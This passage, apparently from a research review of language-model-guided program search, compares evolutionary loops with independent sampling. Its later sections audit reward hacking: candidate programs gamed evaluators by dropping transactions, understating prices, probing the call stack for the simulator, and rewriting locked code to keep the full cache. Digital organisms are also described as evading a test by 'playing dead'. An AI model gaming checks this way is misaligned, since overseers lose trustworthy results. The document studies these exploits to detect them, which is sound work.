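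## Experiments that remove or weaken one half of the system

The calculations do not show how much the model and the loop each contribute in practice. Researchers try to measure this with *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system and record how much worse the rest performs. They can simply remove the loop, which leaves independent sampling from the model. Without the model there would be nothing to select, so they weaken it instead, usually by replacing it with a cheaper one.

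The first evidence for the loop came from its developers. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues supported FunSearch with the records it set. In the AlphaEvolve white paper of May 2025, Novikov and colleagues added ablations. They tested one version that gave the model the same starting program every time and another that used only a small model. On two mathematical problems, averaged over three seed runs, both versions did worse than the full system, so both the evolutionary search and the language model seemed to matter.

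The result comes from only two problems and three runs, and it is hard to interpret. Always returning to the starting program removes the selection of parents by score, the model's access to earlier attempts, and its feedback on what failed. Any of these losses could explain the lower score. Later studies vary them separately, and most also compare the loop with spending the same money without one.

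### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, giving each method $20 of model calls per problem. One was independent sampling. The other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, asks the model for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without error, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts afresh. Neither of the simpler methods selects programs by score until the end, when it returns the best one found.

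Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won four, tied two and lost three. All three methods reached the same value on the two tied problems. Independent sampling did respectably for a method that fits in one file of Python, but these results don't show that it is as good as ShinkaEvolve's loop. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 a problem, so a few of these wins and losses may be luck.

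The two simple methods scored far apart on the Heilbronn problem, which here means placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and conditioned sampling 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's published result. Showing the model earlier programs evidently helped here, even though conditioned sampling chose them at random. But the prompt also listed their scores, which could influence which of the three programs the model built on. The model may therefore have done some of the selection that the search loop normally does.

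The results vary with the kind of task. Gideoni and colleagues also tested heuristics for hard optimization problems, with 50 programs per method, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, they compared the simple methods with AIDE, a system built for such competitions. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. First attempts at these competitions almost never ran, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both simple methods before they could compete.

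How a person states the problem can matter more than the choice of method. One of the nine problems asks for the best constant in an inequality about a function and its Fourier transform, where lower is better. In the formulation that AlphaEvolve used, a candidate sets a few coefficients, and every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the evaluator, which none of the systems could do, to allow more coefficients and rescale the formula for numerical stability. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large.

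Hints in the prompt have a similar effect, but they don't help every method. The standard ShinkaEvolve prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with that advice and in one of three without it. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse. If each system keeps its own prompt, a comparison may therefore reflect the advice more than the search.

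Gideoni and colleagues also found a case where selecting the best-scoring candidate gave misleading results for every method. They had the systems design *scaffolds*, programs that make a series of calls to a language model to answer a question, and scored them on the 30 questions of a mathematics contest, each asked three times. The winning scaffolds scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the next year's contest, where they all did worse than a simple hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. That scaffold's score fell by only about 5 points.

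Noise probably accounts for most of the difference. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 answers per question, so with three answers it is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it is. That overestimate and the harder contest together roughly account for the drop the researchers saw. The overestimate is regressional Goodhart from noise alone, and it affected independent sampling as much as ShinkaEvolve because both return the candidate with the highest measured score. When the researchers retested only the most promising fifth of the scaffolds more thoroughly, independent sampling found one that held up on the new contest and did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

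### Paying for both sides in tokens

A dollar budget treats the methods equally, but most papers count candidates instead. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers meter model use. The team ran three systems with GPT-5 mini as the proposer: OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search as it goes). Each system did 40 seed runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. This made 600 runs in all, with 8,000 candidates from each system on each task. For comparison, the team drew 8,000 independent samples per task and scored them with the same evaluator.

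Generating a candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens in a loop and between 4,000 and 6,000 with independent sampling. The loop's prompt includes the parent and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, while the prompt for an independent sample contains only the task. The loop also uses tokens on failed calls and on calls that steer the search, neither of which adds candidates. An experiment that gives both methods the same number of candidates therefore gives the loop about six times the compute.

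Oved and colleagues then compared the loop with independent sampling, using the same number of tokens for each. In the table, 1.05 means that the loop's best score was 5% higher. Two of the tasks are mathematical, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The other three are planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions (Cloudcast), ordering database transactions, and scheduling language models on servers (PRISM).

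| Task | Independent samples for the price of one loop candidate | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loop won by 23% to 28% in the three Heilbronn pairs, but the difference was 5% or less in the other 12 pairs, one of which it narrowly lost. These figures exclude programs that gamed the evaluator, one of which had given AdaEvolve a fivefold lead on transaction scheduling. When the two mathematical tasks were repeated with Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was again large on Heilbronn and small on circle packing. Tests with a third model on the other three tasks showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.

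The paper's table supports a weaker claim than its abstract, which calls the usual margin "often an accounting artifact". With the exploits removed, the loop's average advantage is 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens, so correcting the accounting removes only about a fifth of it. Most of the 12 close pairs were already close at equal numbers of candidates. The budget probably matters so little because extra draws add little once there are thousands of them. The last doubling of the sample raised its best score by 0.0% on circle packing and 1.4% on Heilbronn.

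The comparison also ends early, when the 8,000 independent samples run out at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then the loops had used only about a fifth of the material in their logs. The loops' scores were still rising while independent sampling had levelled off, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds. Cloudcast is a partial exception. There, the last doubling still improved independent sampling's score by 3.6%, not much less than the loop's lead, and 38% of the samples had returned an error and no score.

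Whether 5% is small depends on the task. In circle packing, 4% of a total near 2.6 is about 0.1, roughly fifty times the 0.0018 by which AlphaEvolve broke the record. An engineer tuning a scheduler might reasonably skip the evolutionary loop if it would add only 2%, but a mathematician trying to break a record would need it, at least with this proposer. Independent sampling did much better on the same problem when Gideoni and colleagues used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, reaching 2.632 against ShinkaEvolve's 2.636. Their prompts and time limits also differed, but the contrast suggests that selection adds less when the proposer is stronger.

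### More seed runs or longer ones

Independent sampling and a single long search are two ends of a range. Someone who can evaluate 8,000 candidates can also run 40 searches of 200 iterations each, or 200 searches of 40. Longer runs give selection more time to build on earlier programs, while a larger number of runs provides more fresh starts, which helps when some runs settle early on a poor idea.

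*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same three systems and five tasks. From the logs of 40 seed runs, it calculates the expected best score for each way of splitting a fixed number of candidates between more runs and longer runs. No split was best in every case. With about 800 candidates on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. With the full 8,000, EvoX's best split on the same task used only 60 iterations per run, because beyond that point starting new runs raised the expected best score more than extending existing ones.

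Rankings also changed with the budget. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve had the best average result from one seed run, 0.0304 against EvoX's 0.0296, but EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350 when the best of 40 runs was counted. On Cloudcast, EvoX moved from last to first. The Heilbronn gaps are tiny, and the Cloudcast reversal may be partly due to a faulty evaluator, since the October audit found an exploit among EvoX's top results on that task. Even so, these changes are a reason to trust single-run comparisons less. ShinkaEvolve's nine single runs in the $20 comparison lasted 500 to 800 generations each, and several shorter runs for the same money might have scored higher or lower.

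### Inheritance and feedback taken apart

In both of these comparisons, the model in the loop sees its parent's code and score, while a model sampled independently sees neither. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied the parent and the feedback separately in 1,750 runs. In most of their tasks, the model writes a prompt that makes another model answer correctly, and in two it writes a short Python function. In one arm, the model always edits the best candidate so far, while in the other it always edits the original starting text and the system keeps the best result. They combined each arm with several ways of showing the model its failures, from four failing examples to a summary of all the failures.

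Having the model edit the best candidate, rather than start from the original text each time, raised accuracy on unseen cases by an average of 0.238 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the seven main tasks. With four failing examples per round, average accuracy was 0.946 when the model edited the best candidate and 0.633 when it started from the original text. Starting from the original text gave an accuracy of only 0.789 even when the model saw a summary of every failure, including the correct answers.

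Feedback without inheritance could even lower the score. One of the Python tasks asks for a function that reads durations in many formats. With no feedback, a model wrote fairly general code that scored 0.633. When the model was given four failures, it concentrated on those formats, dropped others it would have handled, and scored 0.562.

In a test on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the task was to sort questions under 12 labels that the starting prompt did not name, so the model could learn them only from its failures. Without inheritance, it saw the same four failures every round, while with inheritance, a new failure replaced each question that the new prompt answered correctly. But even with inheritance, the first version of the experiment reached an accuracy of only 0.372. Early proposals often changed only the formatting and scored zero, so the loop had nothing to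 select, and two of the ten runs never got past zero.

Yang and Shi then added an instruction telling the proposer to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the prompt. With inheritance, accuracy rose to 0.856, and the final prompts contained an average of 11.7 of the 12 labels. Without inheritance, the prompts contained exactly four labels in all ten runs, and accuracy was 0.317. The gain required both the instruction, which changed what the model wrote, and inheritance, which kept that text for the next round. On a benchmark of translation errors, where the starting prompt already listed all the options, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 0.061.

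The size of the main effect depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Yang and Shi built most of the main tasks by withholding rules that the model had to discover, and they acknowledge that this favours a method that accumulates what it learns. On the two public benchmarks, inheritance added only 0.088, nearly all of it on Banking77. The searches were also short, with 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for code.

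The experiment also does not isolate the effect of selection by score, because the model always edits the best candidate in the inheriting arm and no arm has it edit a random one. The conditioned sampling of Gideoni and colleagues is closer to that missing arm, and it did well. Together, the two studies support letting the model build on earlier work more strongly than they support any particular rule for choosing which work to show it.

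Prompt search also divides its tokens differently from program search. Yang and Shi found that the proposer accounted for 2% to 15% of spending in GEPA, a prompt optimizer. The rest went to scoring the prompts, because every test of a prompt needs further model calls. Sampling prompts independently would therefore save little, so the sixfold price difference in program search should not carry over.

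### Loops without an archive

Some researchers keep selection but drop the archive. According to Oved and colleagues, *Hill sampling for test-time scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) argues that search can work without archives and frameworks, by sampling edits to the best verified solution. Selection is then severe, because every proposal edits the same parent until one beats it. Beck and colleagues report computing effort as elapsed time, so their results are hard to compare with those measured in tokens.

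*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a loop of the same kind that ran overnight on a home computer. Each time, the model, Claude Fable 5.1, saw the best program so far, a scoreboard and a list of its last 12 ideas, and wrote a complete new program. The run cost $27.72 and set new records for ten circle-packing problems with 101 to 114 circles, 2.4% to 5.4% above the old ones. Packomania, the website that has tracked such records since 1998, accepted all ten.

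The run's log shows that the loop contributed much less than the headline implies. The starting program, a conventional numerical optimizer, had already beaten all ten records before the model proposed anything. Based on the totals in the log, it accounted for at least three-quarters of the improvement over the old records. The loop then raised the total over all 12 problems from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%. Nearly all of that gain came from its first five proposals, while the other nine added 0.02 and cost $22.76.

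On the two smaller problems in the run, with 26 and 32 circles, the system came within a millionth of the existing records but beat neither. Many other groups have worked on the 26-circle problem, so the system may have beaten the records for more than a hundred circles mainly because few people had tried hard to improve them. Sander ran no control group, so nobody knows whether 14 independent requests for a better optimizer would have found the remaining 1%.

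### A cheaper model, or more work per candidate

Experiments on the model's half of the system vary either which model writes the candidates or how much work it does on each one. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on an inequality problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its runs cost only 7% to 13% as much, assuming both models used similar amounts of text per call. Selection made up for the cheap model's weaker planning, though the researchers add that the cheap model tends to need relatively more calls on harder problems.

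Yang and Shi found almost no benefit from a stronger proposer when they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 on three tasks with hidden labels or policies. In five conditions, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.069 to a gain of 0.002, while inheritance added 0.380 with the larger model. This isn't surprising, because a model can't work out by reasoning what name a company has given to one of its support queues. When a fact is available only from the evaluator, the search has to get it from there, and planning can help only by using it well afterwards.

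Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, compared two ways of using the same number of tokens in a search. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent that can read files, run programs and correct its errors before it submits a candidate. The other system, OpenEvolve, gets each candidate from a single reply. Both had 40 million tokens to pack 26 circles and used the same pair of OpenAI models. The table gives the best valid result of two runs.

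| System and model | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2 Codex | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1 Codex mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1 Codex mini | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |

Vesper did far better than OpenEvolve with both models. Switching to the smaller model barely changed Vesper's result and cut the cost of the run from $391 to $42. In OpenEvolve, the same switch lowered the result by 0.06. An additional OpenEvolve run, given enough tokens to match Vesper's spending of about $392, produced 4,239 candidates but reached only 2.502. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning about each candidate is a better use of tokens than more candidates.

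OpenEvolve's best figure, 2.54142, helps explain the gap. To five decimals, it is the total for a 5 × 5 grid with one small extra circle, the layout that the made-up example in the first section reached in one step. After 1,510 candidates, the search had almost certainly stopped at this layout. Gideoni and colleagues also got 2.541 from OpenEvolve, with different models and 300 generations. To improve on the grid, a program has to abandon it, and the first attempts at another layout probably score lower. A loop that favours high scorers discourages that step, whereas an agent can try another layout, repair it and submit it only once it beats the grid.

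Part of Vesper's lead may come from the agent's own testing, which is a kind of selection, rather than from reasoning. In *AgenticEvolve*, private experiments improved the results on their own. Vesper and OpenEvolve also differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only one task, with two runs per condition. It shows that doing more work on each candidate can beat generating more candidates, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of private testing.

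### When selection adds something

Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to the problem's long path of improvement, on which editing a good program keeps making it better. On their other tasks, a program written from scratch was almost as good at a fraction of the cost. This agrees with the model of Brandenberger and colleagues, in which a loop outperforms independent draws only if edits preserve what the parent achieved. Banking77 meets that condition in a different way, since each round uncovers facts that the next prompt can keep.

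The condition fails in several ways. The model's first attempt may already score near the ceiling, as it did on PRISM. Reaching a better program may require going through worse-scoring ones, as it does when starting from the grid of circles. Or the scores may be so noisy that the loop keeps lucky candidates instead of good ones. A stronger model can also need so few steps that selection adds little. That would explain why independent sampling reached 2.632 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the loop had a clearer lead when GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and nobody has yet used them to predict which new tasks will benefit from a loop.

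All of these studies measure scores or accuracy, and none compares how often a loop and independent sampling produce exploits. Exploit rates need not follow the same pattern as scores. On transaction scheduling, the loop improved honest programs by only 2% to 4%, but the exploit that Oved and colleagues removed had scored five times as high as the best independent sample. A task can allow few steps of honest improvement but many steps toward a false score, and selection will favor whichever changes keep raising the score.

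## Exploits found by re-examining the records of search runs

Oved and colleagues found the fivefold score on transaction scheduling by rerunning the stored programs. A published best score describes only one program, but the record of a run can contain every candidate with its score and often its parent. An auditor can use that record to work out when an exploit appeared, how many later candidates carried it, and what the result would have been without it. The most direct method is a *re-execution audit*, in which the auditor reruns a stored candidate under a stricter check to see whether it does the task.

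### Three transactions out of three hundred

A database often handles many transactions at once, and when two use the same data, one may have to wait for the other. The task is to find an order that keeps the waiting short. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which applies program search to this and other computer-systems problems, uses a simulator to calculate the *makespan*, the time a whole schedule takes. In one version of the task, OpenEvolve rediscovered a known, legitimate method that starts with a random transaction, then repeatedly samples a few of the remaining ones and appends the one that lengthens the makespan least.

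In an appendix to *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), Oved and colleagues describe a gap in the validity check of the evaluator they used. The evaluator tests each program on three workloads of 100 transactions and converts a makespan of M into a score of 1,000,000 / (1 + M). Its validity check confirms that the returned list is a proper ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all of them. A shorter list usually has a lower makespan, so a program can score higher by leaving transactions out.

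AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, with a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads, dropped about 45 transactions from the third, and scored 4,973.

The September paper kept these programs in its rankings so that the results would stay comparable with earlier work. For the October paper, Oved and colleagues re-ran the best program from each of the 120 seed runs on this task and required it to place every transaction. Three programs failed. Excluding them lowered AdaEvolve's score from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling given the same number of tokens, so nearly all of its apparent advantage had come from the exploit.

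The audit also undermines two of the September findings. AdaEvolve had ranked first even by average score per run, with 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But two of its 40 runs had used the one-transaction exploit. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. The September paper also reported that AdaEvolve peaked at 40 iterations on this task and that further iterations were wasted. Since the peak was the exploit's score, this result shows that the search had found the exploit by iteration 40, but not when schedules that didn't use it stopped improving.

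In the worst seed run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. A run had 200 iterations, so these programs made up at least a third of its output. An auditor who deleted the top program one at a time would have had to delete all 69 to reach one that didn't use the exploit. The calculation of an exploit's growing share of the archive predicts this kind of takeover, but a count taken at the end of a run can't confirm the predicted speed.

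Most published comparisons would probably have missed the exploit. It appeared in two of 40 runs, so someone who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and someone who ran it three times a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run more seeds, and it is one if someone then checks the winner. Without that check, more runs make it more likely that the reported best score is false.

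### What the other evaluators accepted

The October audit covered all five tasks. The table gives the number of seed runs whose best program failed a direct check. Cloudcast, the task of planning data transfers between cloud regions, has a smaller total because seven of its best programs could not be rerun.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Seed runs | Effect on the loop's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
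| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | 5.06 fell to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Wrong transfer price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 fell to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because an existing filter removed them |
| Circle packing | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 | None |

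The pricing exploit on Cloudcast is the hardest of these to catch. A candidate program returns a plan that lists the links to use between regions and the price of each link. The evaluator calculated the bill from those listed prices instead of looking up the real ones, so a program could lower its bill by understating a price. Rerunning the program doesn't expose the exploit, because it reproduces the same wrong price and the same low bill. Checking that all the data arrived doesn't help either, because a mispriced plan can still deliver everything. The auditor has to compare each listed price with the real one.

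The most common exploit did not affect the comparison. On PRISM, which assigns language models to servers, 22 of the 120 winning programs served almost no requests, but the researchers had already used the logged success rates to filter them out. On transaction scheduling, three runs that used an exploit were enough to produce the headline result, because the comparison used the best program rather than a typical one.

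*CORAL* (2026), a paper on search by several agents, had already corrected bugs in evaluators from the same software repository in April. The original PRISM evaluator skipped any test case on which a program crashed or ran out of time, so a program could fail the hard cases and get its score from the easy ones. That may be how the programs that served 2% of requests scored so well. Another evaluator, for spreading the parts of a large model over several processors, ignored any part the program failed to place. *CORAL* also reports that invalid schedules received a score above zero in the transaction scheduling task. Giving them zero would not by itself have stopped AdaEvolve's exploit, because the exploit passed the validity check.

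In several of these gaps, the evaluator measured what the program did but didn't count what it left out. The audit found no exploits in circle packing or Heilbronn, whose evaluators check the complete output. The audit's counts are minimums, though, because it re-ran only the best program of each run and so missed any exploit that a legitimate program had outscored.

### Whether the model or the loop supplied them

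The scores partly show whether independent sampling, with the same model and evaluator, produced the same exploits. Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples on transaction scheduling but give no exploit count. AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 was 5.06 times the best independent score, which must therefore have been about 4,200. Unless the team had already removed exploits from the pool, none of the 8,000 samples used the one-transaction trick. Some may have dropped a few transactions and still scored below 4,200.

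The absence of exploits among 8,000 independent samples is weak evidence that the loop made them more likely. The three methods generated 24,000 candidates on this task, and three runs ended with an exploit as the top-scoring candidate. If each of those exploits originated only once, a new one arose about once in 8,000 candidates. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain none 37% of the time. The model may have been just as likely to write the exploit without a loop.

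The loop's role is much clearer in how the exploit spread than in how it arose. If the model wrote the exploit so rarely, it can't plausibly have invented it 69 separate times in one run, so nearly all of those programs must have inherited it. The model wrote the first copy, since nothing else in the system writes code, and selection multiplied it. It is unclear whether earlier parent programs led the model to the exploit. OpenEvolve's program with about 45 missing transactions shows that omitting only some transactions can outscore every schedule that includes them all, so a search could have reached the extreme version in steps. Tracing the exploiting runs parent by parent would show whether it did.

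None of EvoX's winning programs on transaction scheduling had the exploit, and Oved and colleagues don't explain why. This may be chance. If the three exploiting runs had been distributed at random among the 120, there would be about a 29% chance that none of them was among EvoX's 40. EvoX changes its own rule for choosing parents during a run, which could in principle make a difference, but its top results on Cloudcast still included a mispriced plan.

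The effect of changing the model is similarly uncertain. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5 mini, the three methods produced 118 scheduling winners that the team could check, and all of them placed every transaction. If the two models were equally prone to the exploit, all three cases would still come from GPT-5 mini about 13% of the time. However, Gemini's winners included three Cloudcast plans with false prices.

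Vesper, the system in which a coding agent writes and tests each candidate, provides stronger evidence that the proposer matters. In some of Ishibashi and colleagues' runs on packing 26 circles, a second agent inspected every candidate, and the loop barred any it judged to be an exploit from becoming a parent. Inheritance therefore explains little of the flagged share, which should be close to the rate at which the first agent wrote new exploits. When GPT-5.2 Codex wrote the candidates, 7.8% were flagged, or 16.6% when it could also consult a database of past attempts. When the smaller GPT-5.1 Codex mini wrote them, none of about 376 were flagged, compared with the roughly 29 expected at a rate of 7.8%.

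The inspecting agent was GPT-5.1 Codex mini, so it might have been bad at recognizing exploits from the same model. That is less likely given the runs without inspection, in which the smaller model's score never exceeded 2.636. The larger model's top score in those runs was over ten billion, for a total of radii that should be about 2.6.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but their results suggest that access to the evaluator may matter as much as capability. GPT-5.2 Codex never got an impossible score in OpenEvolve, where it wrote single replies and produced about 1,500 candidates per run. In Vesper, the same model worked as an agent in a directory that contained the evaluation code, and it could run programs there. With one task and two runs per condition, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that of capability.

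An exploit's code sometimes shows that it required planning. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, read high-scoring Cloudcast programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash and found one that examined the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment. It searched for functions with names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner" and tried to use them to score several plans privately before returning the best. A program could drop a transaction by mistake, but a chance edit is unlikely to produce all of these steps.

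Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every Cloudcast score above 0.015 to remove such programs, since legitimate programs reached about 0.01. That cutoff doesn't remove exploits with lower scores. They ran both loops and parallel sampling from a fixed starting program, so their logs could be used to compare how many exploits each method found, but they don't report those counts.

### Two failures in a search for cache policies

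*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces exploits back to particular edits. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token in its key-value (KV) cache. An *eviction policy* decides which tokens to discard to save memory. The researchers used OpenEvolve with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such policies. The evaluator scored how well another model could still find and use information in a long text after losing most of its cache.

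Each policy has one function that rates the tokens and another that returns the positions of the k best. The second function calls a library routine that rearranges the whole list so that the k best come last, and then takes the last k entries. In two of four 500-iteration runs, an edit removed that last step, so the function returned every position and the cache stayed complete. The evaluator never checked the length of the returned list, and the policies scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression.

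Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because the scores were so close to the uncompressed result. They put the missing step back and tested both policies again, with 88% of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2, about as good as some policies designed by people, and the other scored 27.0, although their false scores had been identical. Once a policy keeps every token, its ratings no longer affect the score, so selection can't improve them or stop them from getting worse.

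The two runs had separate archives, so neither could have inherited the mistake from the other, and the model must have made the edit in both. In the 69 scheduling programs, by contrast, the repetition was within a single run and came from selection. The edit is so small that a blind mutation operator that deletes bits of code could have made it, so its recurrence is not evidence of planning.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 iterations on 12 islands. This time, comments in the file marked the rating code as editable and left the function that selects the tokens outside the marked block. At iteration 1,073, the best program had an intact selection function and a rating rule built from the three signals that the researchers' own best policy uses. It scored 90.7, within about half a point of that policy. At iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 replaced it as the best, which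 would have looked like an improvement of nearly five points to someone reading only the scores.

The new program had rewritten the supposedly locked selection function and dropped the same step as before. Its evaluator didn't enforce the length of the list either. The exploit came from a separate lineage, on a different island from the legitimate program. The legitimate lineage had kept the locked code intact only by chance. Earlier in the run, an edit on one of the islands had also cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5. The search did not retain the legitimate lineage's program from iteration 1,073, but Poudel and colleagues recovered it from the records and reported it as the run's result. They treat it cautiously because two companion runs stalled, leaving only one complete run.

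OpenEvolve allowed the rewrite because the version the researchers used applied edits anywhere in the file, regardless of the comments. It is less clear what instructions the model was given. According to the researchers' analysis of the failure, the default prompt asked for improvements to the program and never mentioned a restricted region, but another appendix describes the prompt as asking for changes to the marked block. The file itself contained the markers and a comment explaining them, so the model may have overlooked, misunderstood or ignored the restriction.

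A slip and a deliberate attempt to cheat leave the same line of code, so the log can't be used to tell them apart. The long run used the model with its reasoning turned off, so there is no written reasoning to check, though such reasoning might not have given the real cause anyway. Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to be more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. The Vesper results give some reason to doubt this, because the stronger model produced all the flagged exploits there, but they come from a different task and an agent with much wider access.

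## Exploits reported by the people who ran the searches

Older searches help interpret ambiguous cases like the cache policies, because they involved no language model that could have intended an exploit. Digital evolution, the field that includes genetic programming, applies selection to random changes in programs or simulated creatures. If this blind search produces the same exploits, then an exploit in a language model's output is weak evidence that the model planned it.

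Researchers in digital evolution used to share such stories by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a selection of 32 first-hand anecdotes. Some describe clever, legitimate solutions, but many others involve evaluators that measured the wrong thing or simulators with bugs.

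### Exploits without a language model

GenProg is the system in the collection most similar to today's program search. It repairs faulty software by evolving the code and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The evaluator for transaction scheduling had much the same gap.

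In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the test function gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. Because the deletion helped every candidate equally, selection did not favour the one that made it.

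In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but almost at once it produced controllers that seemed to stop even heavy bombers with hardly any strain on the plane or the pilot. The controllers were actually applying enormous forces. Numbers too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, so it sometimes recorded the most violent stops as the gentlest.

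An engineer who knows aircraft would have been unlikely to find this. They would start with moderate pressures and adjust them, and results get worse as the force increases, until the number overflows. Random changes aren't limited to reasonable values. A language model that writes sensible brake controllers might never submit one that brakes hard enough to trigger the overflow, unless it had read the simulator's code.

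Charles Ofria reported the case that looks most like deception. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and run faster if they complete certain tasks. In one experiment, he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his software measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

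Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms evolved that performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe the first version of the exploit as "playing dead". If a language model had produced it, many readers would take it as proof that the model had planned it.

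### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

The most detailed report from users of a language-model-guided search is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a paper by Georgiev and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of the paper's 67 problems and equalled it on 36. In their conclusions, the researchers describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. They mention two causes: the evaluator checked some conditions only at separate points when they should hold everywhere, and some evaluations relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Tao (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, adds degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions.

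The first problem the team tried shows how hard such flaws are to avoid. The problem is to find how large a certain ratio can be. Its numerator is found by multiplying a function by a shifted copy of itself, integrating the product, and taking the smallest result over all shifts between 0 and 1. Its denominator is the square of the integral of the function's absolute value. Mathematicians had proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 must be false.

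When AlphaEvolve could submit any function, Georgiev and colleagues write, it "always eventually figured out a way to cheat" with highly irregular functions that got impossible scores. A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points, so the estimate can be far from the real integral if the function varies sharply between those points.

Either the model or blind search could have found the integration error first, though the wording suggests a planner. Model calls were the bottleneck, so for each function the model suggested, the evaluator also scored thousands of others made from it by simple transformations. Karl Sims had a similar problem when he evolved simulated swimming creatures using a simple integration method. Some of them twitched small body parts so quickly that the integration errors added up and drove them through the water at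 unrealistic speeds.

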